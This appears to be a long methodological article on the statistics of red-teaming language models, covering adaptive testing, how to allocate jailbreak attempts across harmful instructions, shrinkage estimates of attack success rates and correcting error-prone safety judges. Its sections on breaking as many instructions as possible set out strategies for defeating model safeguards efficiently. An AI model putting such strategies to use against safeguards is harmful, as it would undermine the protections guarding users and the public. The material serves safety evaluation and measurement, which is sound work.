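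If the standard error were 0.1, the average difference should be about 0.08. ATLAS did better than that on TruthfulQA, but on HellaSwag and WinoGrande the actual error was nearly twice as large, possibly because the formula ignores errors in the item parameters. Those errors can also mislead the selection. The reduction in items is also smaller when adaptive selection is compared with simple random sampling instead of the full benchmark. When Li and colleagues predicted each model's plain accuracy, adaptive selection needed roughly half as many items as random sampling for a similar error. On HellaSwag, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points with 41 adaptive items and 2.4 with 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, they were off by 2.3 points with 48 adaptive items and 2.1 with 100 random ones.

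In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) took on the harder problem of predicting a model's accuracy on 112 kinds of task that it had not yet attempted. They replaced the single ability with a general ability and three others, and selected the items that would most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions. After 16 items, the average error was below 7 percentage points. Dividing each item's value by the number of tokens it was expected to use reduced the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens, without regard to information, worked poorly.

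Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, that an adaptive test has to wait for each response before choosing the next item, whereas a fixed set of items can run all at once. An adaptive test may therefore take longer even when it uses less computing. It may also need almost the full benchmark to separate two models of nearly equal ability.

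All three methods also depend on records from earlier models, and those records become less useful as new models are released. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on models released before May 2024 and tried it on later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Hofmann and colleagues describe a stricter limit. Questions that no calibration model answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't measure differences between models that reach that level. A safety test would have the same problem if the target model were safer than every model in the calibration sample.

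### Calibrating new items while the test is running

Exam boards have to keep adding items because old ones leak or go out of date. *Online calibration* lets them do this without a separate trial by including new items unscored in the live exam, like the nursing exam's tryout items. These often come near the end, when the ability estimates are most precise. The board estimates each examinee's ability from the established items, then estimates the new item's parameters from how often examinees of different abilities pass it.

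Suppose one large group of examinees has ability −1 and another has ability 1, as estimated from the established items. If 30% of the first group and 80% of the second pass a new item, the log-odds of passing are −0.85 and 1.39. They rise by 2.24 over two units of ability, so the item's discrimination is 1.12. The log-odds are zero at an ability of −0.24, which is the item's difficulty. With examinees at many abilities, the software estimates both values by logistic regression, one item at a time.

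This simple version, Method A, treats the ability estimates as exact. Jewsbury and Nydick (2026), in *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration*, explain that errors in those estimates pull the new item's estimated discrimination towards zero. By analogy with ordinary linear regression, if true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, the slope shrinks by about a fifth. OEM avoids this by averaging over each examinee's plausible abilities. MEM repeats the calculation and also uses responses to the new items to estimate ability. That uses more of the data, but a faulty new item can then distort the ability estimates used to judge it. Jewsbury and Nydick keep the new responses out of the ability estimates and correct the shrinkage with a formula.

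Every version uses a set of established items as its anchor. A red team with a new attack method has no such anchor, because it has no instructions whose difficulty is known for that method and its judge. Even if an anchor determined the target model's ability, the team couldn't separate a new instruction's discrimination from its difficulty using results from that model alone.

Items can be calibrated without an anchor when there are enough test-takers. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Elo chess rating system. It treats each response as a match between examinee and item, and a surprising result moves both ratings. If an examinee fails an item they had an 80% chance of passing, and the step size is 0.4 for both, the ability estimate falls by 0.32 and the item's difficulty rises by the same amount. On real exam data,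 the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.997 with those from a full item response model.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated tests that chose items adaptively while the difficulties were still unknown, with an average of 200 responses per item. When each item measured only one of several abilities, fully adaptive selection concentrated the responses on some items and made the difficulty estimates worse. Selecting items at random first and adaptively afterwards improved the estimates. The closest equivalent for a red team would be to give every instruction a few attempts before concentrating on any. But the simulated exams had hundreds of examinees, whose differing abilities helped to estimate each item's difficulty. With a single target model, a red team can't use extra attempts on one instruction to estimate the difficulty of another unless it assumes the two difficulties are related.

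## Which instruction to attempt next depends on the red team's goal

An adaptive exam has one goal, to measure ability, but red teams have several, and the best next attempt depends on which one the team is pursuing. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) compares two general goals: finding as many members of a class as possible, such as fraudulent payments, and estimating how large the class is. With one check left, someone searching for fraud should check the payment most likely to be fraudulent, while someone estimating the amount of fraud should check the payment whose result will leave the estimate least uncertain.

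A red team might want to place the target model on an ability scale, estimate the average success rate over a test set, limit the risk from the most harmful instructions, or break as many instructions as possible. An instruction is *broken* once an attempt on it succeeds. Suppose the team has ten attempts and five instructions, with known success rates of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The table shows how the best rule for each goal divides the attempts.

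| Success rate | Ability | Average success rate | Gravest instruction | Most broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The ability column assumes that all instructions have equal discrimination. The "gravest instruction" column assumes that a success on the 0.01 instruction would be 100 times as harmful as a success on any other. The last column gives averages because the team moves on whenever an instruction breaks.

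### Measuring ability or the average success rate

To measure ability, the team can use the exam's rule and pick the instruction with the most Fisher information, $a^2p(1-p)$. If $a=1$ for every instruction, that is 0.24 for the 0.6 instruction and 0.01 for the 0.01 instruction. Ten attempts on the 0.6 instruction give a standard error of 0.65 on the ability scale, compared with 0.93 for two attempts on each instruction. Discrimination can change the choice. If the 0.1 instruction had $a=2$, its information would be 0.36 and the team would make all ten attempts on it.

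Examiners would not ask the same question ten times, and a red team should be wary of using one instruction for all its attempts. If calibration overestimated that instruction's difficulty by half a unit, the ability estimate would also be half a unit too high, however many attempts the team made. Capping the attempts per instruction makes the estimate somewhat less precise but also less dependent on any one calibration error.

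The average success rate needs no ability scale. The team estimates each instruction's rate from its own attempts and then averages the estimates over the $N$ instructions. If instruction $i$ gets $n_i$ attempts, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

Apart from the constant $1/N^2$, one more attempt on instruction $i$ lowers this by $p_i(1-p_i)/[n_i(n_i+1)]$. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always taking the largest reduction gives the best possible division into whole attempts. When the numbers are large, the reductions are equal if $p_i(1-p_i)/n_i^2$ is the same for every instruction, so

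$$n_i\propto\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

This is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. An instruction with $p=0.5$ gets about 3.6 times as many attempts as one with $p=0.02$, because the square roots of $p(1-p)$ are 0.5 and 0.14. If attempts on some instructions cost more, the team divides each instruction's share by the square root of its cost per attempt.

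In the five-instruction example, every instruction first gets one attempt, since the team can't estimate a rate without any. The other five attempts go where they reduce the standard error most, which brings the totals to 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The true average success rate is 20.8%, and the standard error of the estimate is 9.7 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when each instruction gets two attempts. The team must average the five separate rates. Pooling the ten results would give 29% on average, because the easiest instructions received the most attempts.

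Neyman allocation requires the rates that the team wants to estimate. Jo and Wilson propose a two-step version that queries the model a few times on every question, computes each question's standard deviation, and divides the rest of the budget accordingly. With few trials, the estimated standard deviations can be badly wrong. For an instruction with $p=0.1$, two attempts both fail 81% of the time, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero and the instruction gets no further attempts.

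Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much this matters on 107 combinations of benchmark and language model. Knowing the true success rates would have cut the variance by about 60% compared with even allocation. A two-step method based on the raw pilot results, even after they had tuned it in hindsight, cut it by only 6% with an average of eight runs per question and by 8.5% with 64. Their own method also starts with a pilot, but it uses the results on all the questions to estimate how much success rates vary, so a question with no successes still has some estimated variance. It cut the variance by 13% with eight runs per question and by 34% with 64.

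Morikawa and colleagues have another way to avoid committing too early. Before choosing where to sample next, they draw a plausible variance at random for each group of examples. When they replayed a real dataset of online comments, this lowered the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation, while rules that used the raw estimates directly could do more than ten times worse after a small pilot. So estimated difficulty can help with measurement, though the gain is modest with small budgets. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) found no earlier work showing when an adaptive scheme beats uniform sampling with a finite sample.

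Attempts may be better spent on additional instructions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) compared ways to split a fixed number of attempts when estimating the risk from repeated jailbreak attempts. With about 8,000 attempts, ten on each of roughly 800 instructions gave the smallest error among the splits tested. HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has only 159 in the version used there, so a team restricted to it should use them all and spend the remaining budget on more attempts at each.

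The best split also depends on how the team will report its uncertainty. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) considers confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing, and the split that makes those intervals narrowest differs from Neyman's.

### Limiting the risk from the gravest instructions

An average gives equal weight to a success on a minor fraud instruction and a success on a biological weapons instruction. If the team wants a guarantee about biological weapons instructions, it has to make attempts on them even though most or all of those attempts will fail.

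Suppose $n$ attempts on an instruction have all failed. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is then $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. If one success would do harm $h$, the expected harm per attempt could be as high as $3h/n$. The team can minimise the largest of these limits by keeping them equal, which means making $n$ proportional to $h$, regardless of the expected success rate.

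In the example, ten failures on the 0.01 instruction still leave an upper limit of 26%. Multiplying that by the instruction's harm of 100 gives 26, whereas the product for any other instruction can't exceed 1, even if the team never tries it. All ten attempts therefore go to the 0.01 instruction, but they are far too few to bring its upper limit below 1%, which would take 299 straight failures.

A team that wants to estimate average harm, and doesn't need a guarantee for each instruction, can adapt Neyman allocation. Morikawa and colleagues' derivation gives each group a weight, and if that weight is harm, $h$, then $n\propto h\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The 0.01 instruction would get about 87% of the attempts. This rule is sensible for estimating an average, but it can neglect rare disasters. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation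 may rarely sample the prompts with the largest possible downside, in which case evidence for a safe decision builds up slowly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the worst rate in a set and the number of prompts whose rates pass a threshold as separate targets from the mean.

### Breaking as many instructions as possible

A team looking for as many different failures as possible gains nothing from breaking the same instruction twice. If it knows each instruction's success rate, it should keep attempting the one with the highest rate until it breaks, then move to the next highest. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) describes the same rule in job scheduling, for jobs that each have a constant chance of finishing in the next time step.

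With ten attempts, this rule breaks 2.38 of the five instructions on average. Two attempts on each would break

$$0.84+0.51+0.19+0.06+0.02=1.62.$$

Part of the difference comes simply from not repeating broken instructions. The table separates this from the value of knowing the rates.

| | Attempts fixed in advance | Moves on at each success |
|---|---|---|
| Rates unknown | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| Rates known | 1.97 | 2.38 |

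The 1.79 comes from rotating through the instructions in the order listed and skipping any that have broken. The 1.97 comes from the best plan the team could fix beforehand. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, derives such plans for sampling answers to reasoning questions. Once an instruction with success rate $p$ has $m$ planned attempts, one more adds $p(1-p)^m$ to the expected number of successes, so the planner assigns each attempt to the instruction with the largest gain until the budget is used up. Here the plan makes three, four and three attempts on the three easiest instructions and none on the others. Moving on at success therefore adds 0.17 when the rates are unknown and 0.41 when they are known, because a team that knows the rates can make better use of the attempts it saves.

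#### Why the highest expected rate comes first

The rule also works when the success rates are uncertain. An instruction's *expected rate* is the chance that the next attempt on it succeeds, given the results so far. Always attempting the unbroken instruction with the highest expected rate is an optimal strategy if the instructions are independent of each other, all attempts cost the same, and a failure never raises the expected rate of the instruction attempted.

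The proof is by induction on the number of attempts left. The claim is obvious with one attempt left. Suppose it holds with $m-1$ attempts left, and the team now has $m$. Let H be the instruction with the highest expected rate, and suppose the team first attempts some other instruction, L.

If L breaks, it drops out. If it doesn't, its expected rate stays the same or falls. Either way H still has the highest expected rate, so by assumption the best second attempt is on H. Because the two instructions are independent, attempting H and then L gives every combination of results with the same probability as attempting L and then H. Starting with H is therefore at least as good as starting with L, and it leaves the team free to choose something better than L for the second attempt. This proves the claim for $m$ attempts.

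When the rates are known, a failure leaves them unchanged, so the assumption holds and the rule for known rates follows.

#### Why trial results lead back to even allocation

Suppose the team has no reason, before it starts, to expect any instruction to be easier than another. Formally, each instruction's success rate is drawn independently from the same prior distribution, and attempts on an instruction are independent given that rate.

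Let $r_k$ be the expected rate of an instruction after $k$ failures and no successes, and let $v_k$ be the variance that remains in the team's beliefs about $p$. By Bayes' rule, another failure multiplies the weight on each possible value of $p$ by $1-p$. The new expected rate is therefore

$$r_{k+1}=\frac{E_k[p(1-p)]}{E_k[1-p]}=\frac{r_k-r_k^2-v_k}{1-r_k}=r_k-\frac{v_k}{1-r_k},$$

where $E_k$ averages over the beliefs after $k$ failures. Since the last term can't be negative, a failure always lowers the expected rate unless the team already knows $p$ exactly.

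Every attempt on an unbroken instruction has failed, so its expected success rate depends only on how many attempts it has had, and the instruction with the fewest has the highest expected rate. The best rule is therefore to always attempt the least-tried unbroken instruction, which is the same as allocating attempts evenly and dropping each instruction once it is broken.

So under these assumptions, estimating difficulty from the trials themselves doesn't help discovery, because any such estimate ranks the unbroken instructions in the same order as a simple count of attempts. The team doesn't need to know the prior, since every prior gives the same ranking.

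Failures can only send a team with a shared prior to an instruction with fewer failures, which rotation already does. This is true even though failures can be very informative. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where a small Llama model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but the measured rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Ten failures on one of these problems are strong evidence that it is hard.

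Retrying one instruction until it breaks can break fewer instructions overall than spreading attempts across many. If each instruction's success rate has a Beta prior, a common choice for probabilities, with parameters 0.5 and 2, the expected rate after $k$ failures is $0.5/(2.5+k)$. This is 0.20 for an untried instruction, 0.14 after one failure and 0.04 after ten. With ten instructions and ten attempts, trying each instruction once breaks two on average, while retrying each until it breaks before moving on breaks only 1.1.

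In the better-known *multi-armed bandit* problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A win is a reason to play the same machine again, so the gambler must balance trying new machines against returning to good ones. The result here differs because a red team that counts broken instructions never returns to one it has already broken.

The closer comparison is with a computer that has to finish jobs of unknown length. An attempt is a unit of computing time, and breaking an instruction is finishing a job. *The Foreground-Background queue* (Nuyens, 2004) reviews a theorem by Rhonda Righter and George Shanthikumar that applies here. If a job becomes less likely to finish in the next moment the longer it has run, then always running the job that has had the least time so far leaves the fewest unfinished jobs at every point in time. This holds even if new jobs arrive along the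 way. A red team that adds instructions halfway through should therefore give them as many attempts as the old ones have had before returning to the old ones.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes a more general scheduling method, which gives each job an index and always serves the job with the highest one. The index is the best available ratio of the chance of finishing to the expected time spent. This method minimises the expected time until $k$ jobs are finished, for every $k$. *Properties of the Gittins Index with Application to Optimal Scheduling* (Aalto, Ayesta and Righter, 2010) proves that when the chance of finishing falls with time served, the index equals the current chance of finishing. For a red team that uses the same prior for every instruction, spreading attempts evenly therefore also minimises the expected number of attempts needed to break any given number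 of instructions, from one to the whole set.

### When rotation is no longer best

The derivation depends on its assumptions, and several of them are likely to fail in practice.

An attack method may learn from its failures. Suppose the first attempt on any instruction always fails and the second succeeds half the time. With two instructions and two attempts, trying each once breaks neither, while spending both attempts on one breaks 0.5 instructions on average. Nuyens shows more generally that if the chance of finishing rises with time served, serving the least-served job becomes the worst choice instead of the best. More realistically, an attack method might improve for a while and then become less likely to succeed as it runs out of new approaches. Aalto and colleagues show that when the chance of finishing rises and then falls, the best policy gives each job an uninterrupted run up to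 some threshold and then shares time equally among those still unfinished.

Partial-success scores also affect which instruction to attempt next, because they distinguish near misses from plain failures. Suppose that half the instructions have a success rate of 0.2 and the other half can't be broken. A judge marks half of the failed attempts on the breakable instructions as near misses, but only 5% of those on the unbreakable ones. An untried instruction has an expected success rate of 0.10. That falls to 0.06 after one plain failure but rises to 0.18 after one near miss, so the team should retry an instruction that produced a near miss before trying a new one.

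Research on reasoning questions uses similar signals. Nguyen samples two answers to each question and uses the remaining budget on questions where the two answers disagree. This raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over splitting the budget equally. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats the same task as a bandit problem. Its algorithms directed compute towards the solvable queries in sets that also contained unsolvable ones.

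The assumption of independence fails when instructions are related. Garnett and colleagues give a small example in which one check shows whether an item is a target. Two linked items are both targets with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise neither is. A third is a target with a higher probability $\delta$. With two checks, starting with the third item finds $\varepsilon+\delta$ targets on average. Starting with one of the linked pair finds $2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\delta$, because if that item is a target, the other is too. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.3$, the averages are 0.50 and 0.64.

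A red team could use this if, for example, several instructions ask for closely related information. But the best order is hard to find. Garnett and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can improve the result by an arbitrarily large factor, and *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best possible.

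Attempts may also take different amounts of time. If an expert needs an hour for an attempt on one instruction and a minute for another, the expected rate alone is a poor guide. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) covers the problem of finding one object hidden among several boxes, where the searcher should open the box with the highest probability of success per unit of search time and update the probabilities after each failed search. The same ratio is a reasonable rule for a red team, although it need not be exactly optimal when the budget is fixed, because the last few attempts may not fit. Switching between instructions can also take time. In *Queuing for Inference* (2026), which studies how servers schedule language-model requests, each interruption adds overhead, so a rule that keeps returning to the least-served job can waste a lot of capacity. Human experts who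 need time to get into a topic would have a similar reason to make several attempts on one instruction before moving on.

The most useful exception for a red team occurs when it has reason, before testing, to expect some instructions to be easier to break than others. It should still choose the instruction with the highest expected success rate. Suppose the team expects an average success rate of 0.20 for fraud instructions, with the Beta prior used above, and 0.05 for weapons instructions. A fraud instruction's expected rate is 0.053 after seven failures and 0.048 after eight, so the team should make up to eight attempts on every fraud instruction before trying any weapons instruction. This will break more instructions than rotation would if the team's expectations are roughly right, but if they are wrong, it could spend most of its budget on the harder group.

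## How well a few trials reveal an instruction's difficulty

A red team that allocates attempts by success rate must first estimate each instruction's rate, usually from a handful of trials. Adaptive tests start from far more data. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 language models on medical exam questions whose difficulties came from the answers of more than 40,000 students. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fitted an item response model to success rates based on as many as 2,500 samples per question. Their simulations assume that each rate has a standard error of 0.01, which would take 900 attempts on an instruction with a success rate of 0.1. A red team with 2,000 attempts and 100 instructions can make an average of twenty attempts on each.

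### The error in one estimate

Suppose a team makes $n$ independent trials on an instruction with success rate $p$, and $k$ of them succeed. The raw estimate $k/n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in $p$ changes the attack difficulty, $\ln[(1-p)/p]$, by $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as much, so the standard error of the attack difficulty is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

With ten trials, the standard error is 0.63 if $p=0.5$ and 1.05 if $p=0.1$. An error of 1.05 is large because at $p=0.1$, where the true attack difficulty is 2.2, an estimate one standard error off would put the success rate at 4% or 24%.

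The table shows how many trials bring the standard error down to 0.3.

| Success rate | Trials needed | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 123 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1,120 | 11 |

When successes are rare, the precision of a difficulty estimate depends almost entirely on how many successes the team has seen. About eleven are enough for a standard error of 0.3, but collecting eleven on a hard instruction takes a very long time. Estimating the difficulty of 100 instructions this precisely would take about 12,300 attempts if every success rate were 0.1.

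The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. At $p=0.1$, all ten trials fail 35% of the time. The raw success rate is then zero and the estimated attack difficulty is infinite. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the counts, which gives an attack difficulty of 3.0 after ten failures, whether the true success rate is one in ten or one in a million. One success in ten trials still leaves the true rate very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%.

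### Getting the order right

A team may not need precise success rates if it only wants to know which of two instructions is easier to break. If attempts succeed with probability $p=0.1$ on one instruction and $p=0.02$ on another, ten trials on each will show more successes for the easier one 58% of the time. The two tie 35% of the time, usually with no successes on either, and the harder one shows more successes 7% of the time. Forty trials on each raise the chance of the right order to 91%.

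That gap is wide, and narrower ones are much harder to detect. If two instructions have success rates of 0.02 and 0.01, ten trials on each produce a tie 75% of the time and the right order only 17% of the time.

Small samples can also make equally difficult instructions look different. Suppose 100 instructions all have a success rate of 0.1 and the team makes ten trials on each. About 35 will have no successes, and about seven will have three or more. A team that relied on these results alone would sort the instructions into hard and easy groups, although the next attempt has the same chance of success on every one.

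The team can check whether the instructions differ in difficulty by looking at how much their success counts vary. If all 100 instructions have $p=0.1$, the number of successes in ten trials has a variance of $np(1-p)=0.9$. A variance well above 0.9 is evidence that the instructions differ. It doesn't show which ones are easy, but it helps the team decide how far to trust each instruction's own result.

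### Shrinking the estimates

The *beta-binomial model* makes that decision systematically. It assumes that the success rates of the instructions follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the trials on each instruction are independent given its rate. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The prior therefore counts as $\alpha+\beta$ extra trials, of which $\alpha$ succeeded. The same estimate is also a weighted average,

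$$w\,\frac{k}{n}+(1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

which pulls the raw rate towards the average over all instructions. This is *shrinkage*, and it is strongest when there are few trials.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses this model for jailbreak attempts. One of its simulations sets $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, which describes a fairly well-defended target model. The average success rate is 9%, but 30% of instructions have rates below 1% and 15% have rates above 20%. With ten trials, the estimates are as follows.

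| Successes in ten trials | Raw rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Shrinkage can change the order of instructions only when they have had different numbers of trials. For example, an instruction with one success in two trials has a higher raw success rate than one with three in ten, at 50% against 30%. The shrunken estimates are 22% and 24%, so the second instruction is slightly the better prospect.

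Shrinking the raw rates improves accuracy most when trials are scarce. A team that ran no trials and assumed the average rate of 9% for every instruction would have a typical (root mean square) error of 12.4 percentage points. With three trials per instruction, the error is 15.0 points for raw rates, which is worse than running no trials, and 9.5 for shrunken rates. With ten trials, the errors are 8.2 and 6.8 points. By forty trials, they are almost the same.

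In practice the team also has to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It might be tempted to fit a Beta distribution to the raw rates, but these vary more than the true rates because they include sampling noise. With ten trials per instruction, matching the mean and variance of the raw rates would on average give $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=2.5$ instead of 0.4 and 4, and so too little shrinkage. The better method finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable, given that

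$$\Pr(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This allows for the noise and also works when instructions have had different numbers of trials.

In the simulation of 159 instructions, the fitted values were much better with ten trials per instruction than with five, and almost as good with fifty as with a thousand. So the overall distribution of success rates becomes clear quite early, while the team still knows little about any particular instruction, because every instruction contributes to the distribution.

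Ten trials can reveal little about an instruction's difficulty when none of them succeeds. Under this prior, 59% of the whole set have no successes in ten trials, and all of these instructions get the same estimated success rate of 0.03. About half of them have true rates below 1%, but roughly one in fifteen has a rate above 10%. Shrinkage could tell them apart only with other information, for example if the team fitted a separate prior to each area of harm.

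### Whether a second batch of trials would agree

One way to judge the stability of difficulty estimates is to imagine repeating the whole exercise. The team makes $n$ trials on every instruction, then another $n$, and correlates the two sets of success rates. Each set varies partly because the instructions differ and partly by chance, and only the real differences carry over from one set to the other. The correlation is therefore

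$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)+E[p(1-p)]/n}.$$

For a Beta distribution, $E[p(1-p)]$ is exactly $\alpha+\beta$ times $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, so this simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

which is also the weight $w$ that shrinkage gives to the raw rate. In the example, $\alpha+\beta=4.4$.

Psychometricians call this share of real variation the *reliability* of a measurement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that reliability should exceed 0.7. Eleven trials per instruction would be enough to exceed that here, but the table shows why this is less encouraging for a red team than it sounds.

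| Trials per instruction | Correlation, all instructions | Correlation, success rates below 5% | Instructions broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 63% |

By the time the correlation reaches 0.90, the trials have already broken 63% of the instructions. A team that only wants to break each instruction once no longer needs estimates for those. It needs to rank the remaining 37%, but these all have the same estimate because all forty trials failed on each of them.

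The high correlation comes mostly from the easy instructions. Success rates of 0.4 and 0.02 are easy to tell apart, and a few such contrasts are enough to produce a high correlation between two batches of trials. Under this prior, 55% of instructions have success rates below 5%, and among those the correlation is only 0.38 even with forty trials each. Two instructions with success rates of 0.02 and 0.01 would be ranked correctly 42% of the time, tied 40% and reversed 17%. A team that reports the reliability of its difficulty estimates should therefore report it separately for the hard instructions.

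The figures depend on the prior. The Best-of-N study found that common combinations of attack method, target model and judge often had $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2. Their sum is then below 3, so ten trials would give a correlation above 0.77. A better-defended target model could easily give a lower correlation than the example. If $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=9.9$, the average success rate is 1% and ten trials give a correlation of 0.5.

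### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it recognises 90% of real successes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly rejects 97% of failures (its *specificity*). This is realistic for a good model judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports 87% and 97% for a model that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. If an instruction's true success rate is 0.02, the judge records successes at a rate of

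$$0.9\times0.02+0.03\times0.98=0.047.$$

The recorded rate is more than twice the true one, and only 38% of the recorded successes are real. An instruction that can't be broken has a recorded rate of 0.03. The team would need about 980 trials on each instruction to separate the two recorded rates by two standard errors. With a perfect judge, a single success would show that an instruction can be broken, and 149 attempts on the breakable one would give a 95% chance of seeing a success.

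False alarms also make it more difficult to rank the hard instructions reliably. In the beta-binomial example, this judge would lower the correlation between two batches of ten from 0.69 to 0.58. Among instructions with success rates below 5%, it would lower the correlation between batches of forty from 0.38 to 0.13.

#### Correcting the rates

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the recorded rate $r$:

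$$\hat p=\frac{r+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening. It corrects a recorded rate of 0.047 to 0.02. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges and show when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. For the judge in this example, the recorded rate is too high when an instruction's true success rate is below 23% and too low when it is above 23%.

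The correction is useful for averages over many attempts but does little for a single instruction. With ten trials and a true success rate of 0.02, the corrected estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.08. If the judge records no successes, the corrected estimate is −0.03, which analysts usually replace with zero. Building the judge's errors into the beta-binomial model is better. One recorded success in ten then gives an estimate of about 0.07 instead of 0.10, because the model allows for the chance that the success was a false alarm.

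Either method needs good estimates of the judge's error rates, which come from human-labelled responses. The 97% specificity in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is based on 94 examples, three of which the model got wrong. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from under 1% to about 9%. If a red team had that much evidence about its judge and recorded a success rate of 4.7%, it could not rule out that every recorded success was a false alarm.

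Lee and colleagues' variance formula also shows how to split labelling between failures and successes. When the true success rate is 2%, an error in the specificity distorts the corrected rate 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. For the example judge, the best split is about 28 failures for each success. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten of each first, then using those results to decide how to split the rest.

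The formula divides by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the example judge, J is 0.87. When J is small, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two model judges that graded answers to mathematics and biology questions and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. At 0.09, the correction multiplies the sampling error of the recorded rate by about eleven.

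Fiedler also found that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it grades. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one language model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's calibration to correct both sets of results can therefore make a comparison worse. In one case, this correction ranked the weaker model above the stronger one with high confidence. A red team that changes target models would need to check its judge again.

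#### How reliable safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most direct recent evidence, used 100 instructions, five attack methods and four target models with public parameters. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, well below the 38% in the worked example. The labellers also counted attempts to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong, so the share of responses that were both harmful and useful was probably lower still.

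The study then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On unmodified requests, for example, one judge was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another. Changing the score threshold for classifying a response as harmful didn't fix the problem.

The four judges would be much more accurate over all attempts than these alarming results suggest. Every labelled response had already been marked a success by one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of a red team's results and that any judge should recognise. The study does show that a recorded success is weak evidence until somebody checks it. This matters most for hard instructions, because their difficulty estimates are determined by rare recorded successes.

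Repeated attempts also give false alarms more chances to occur. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

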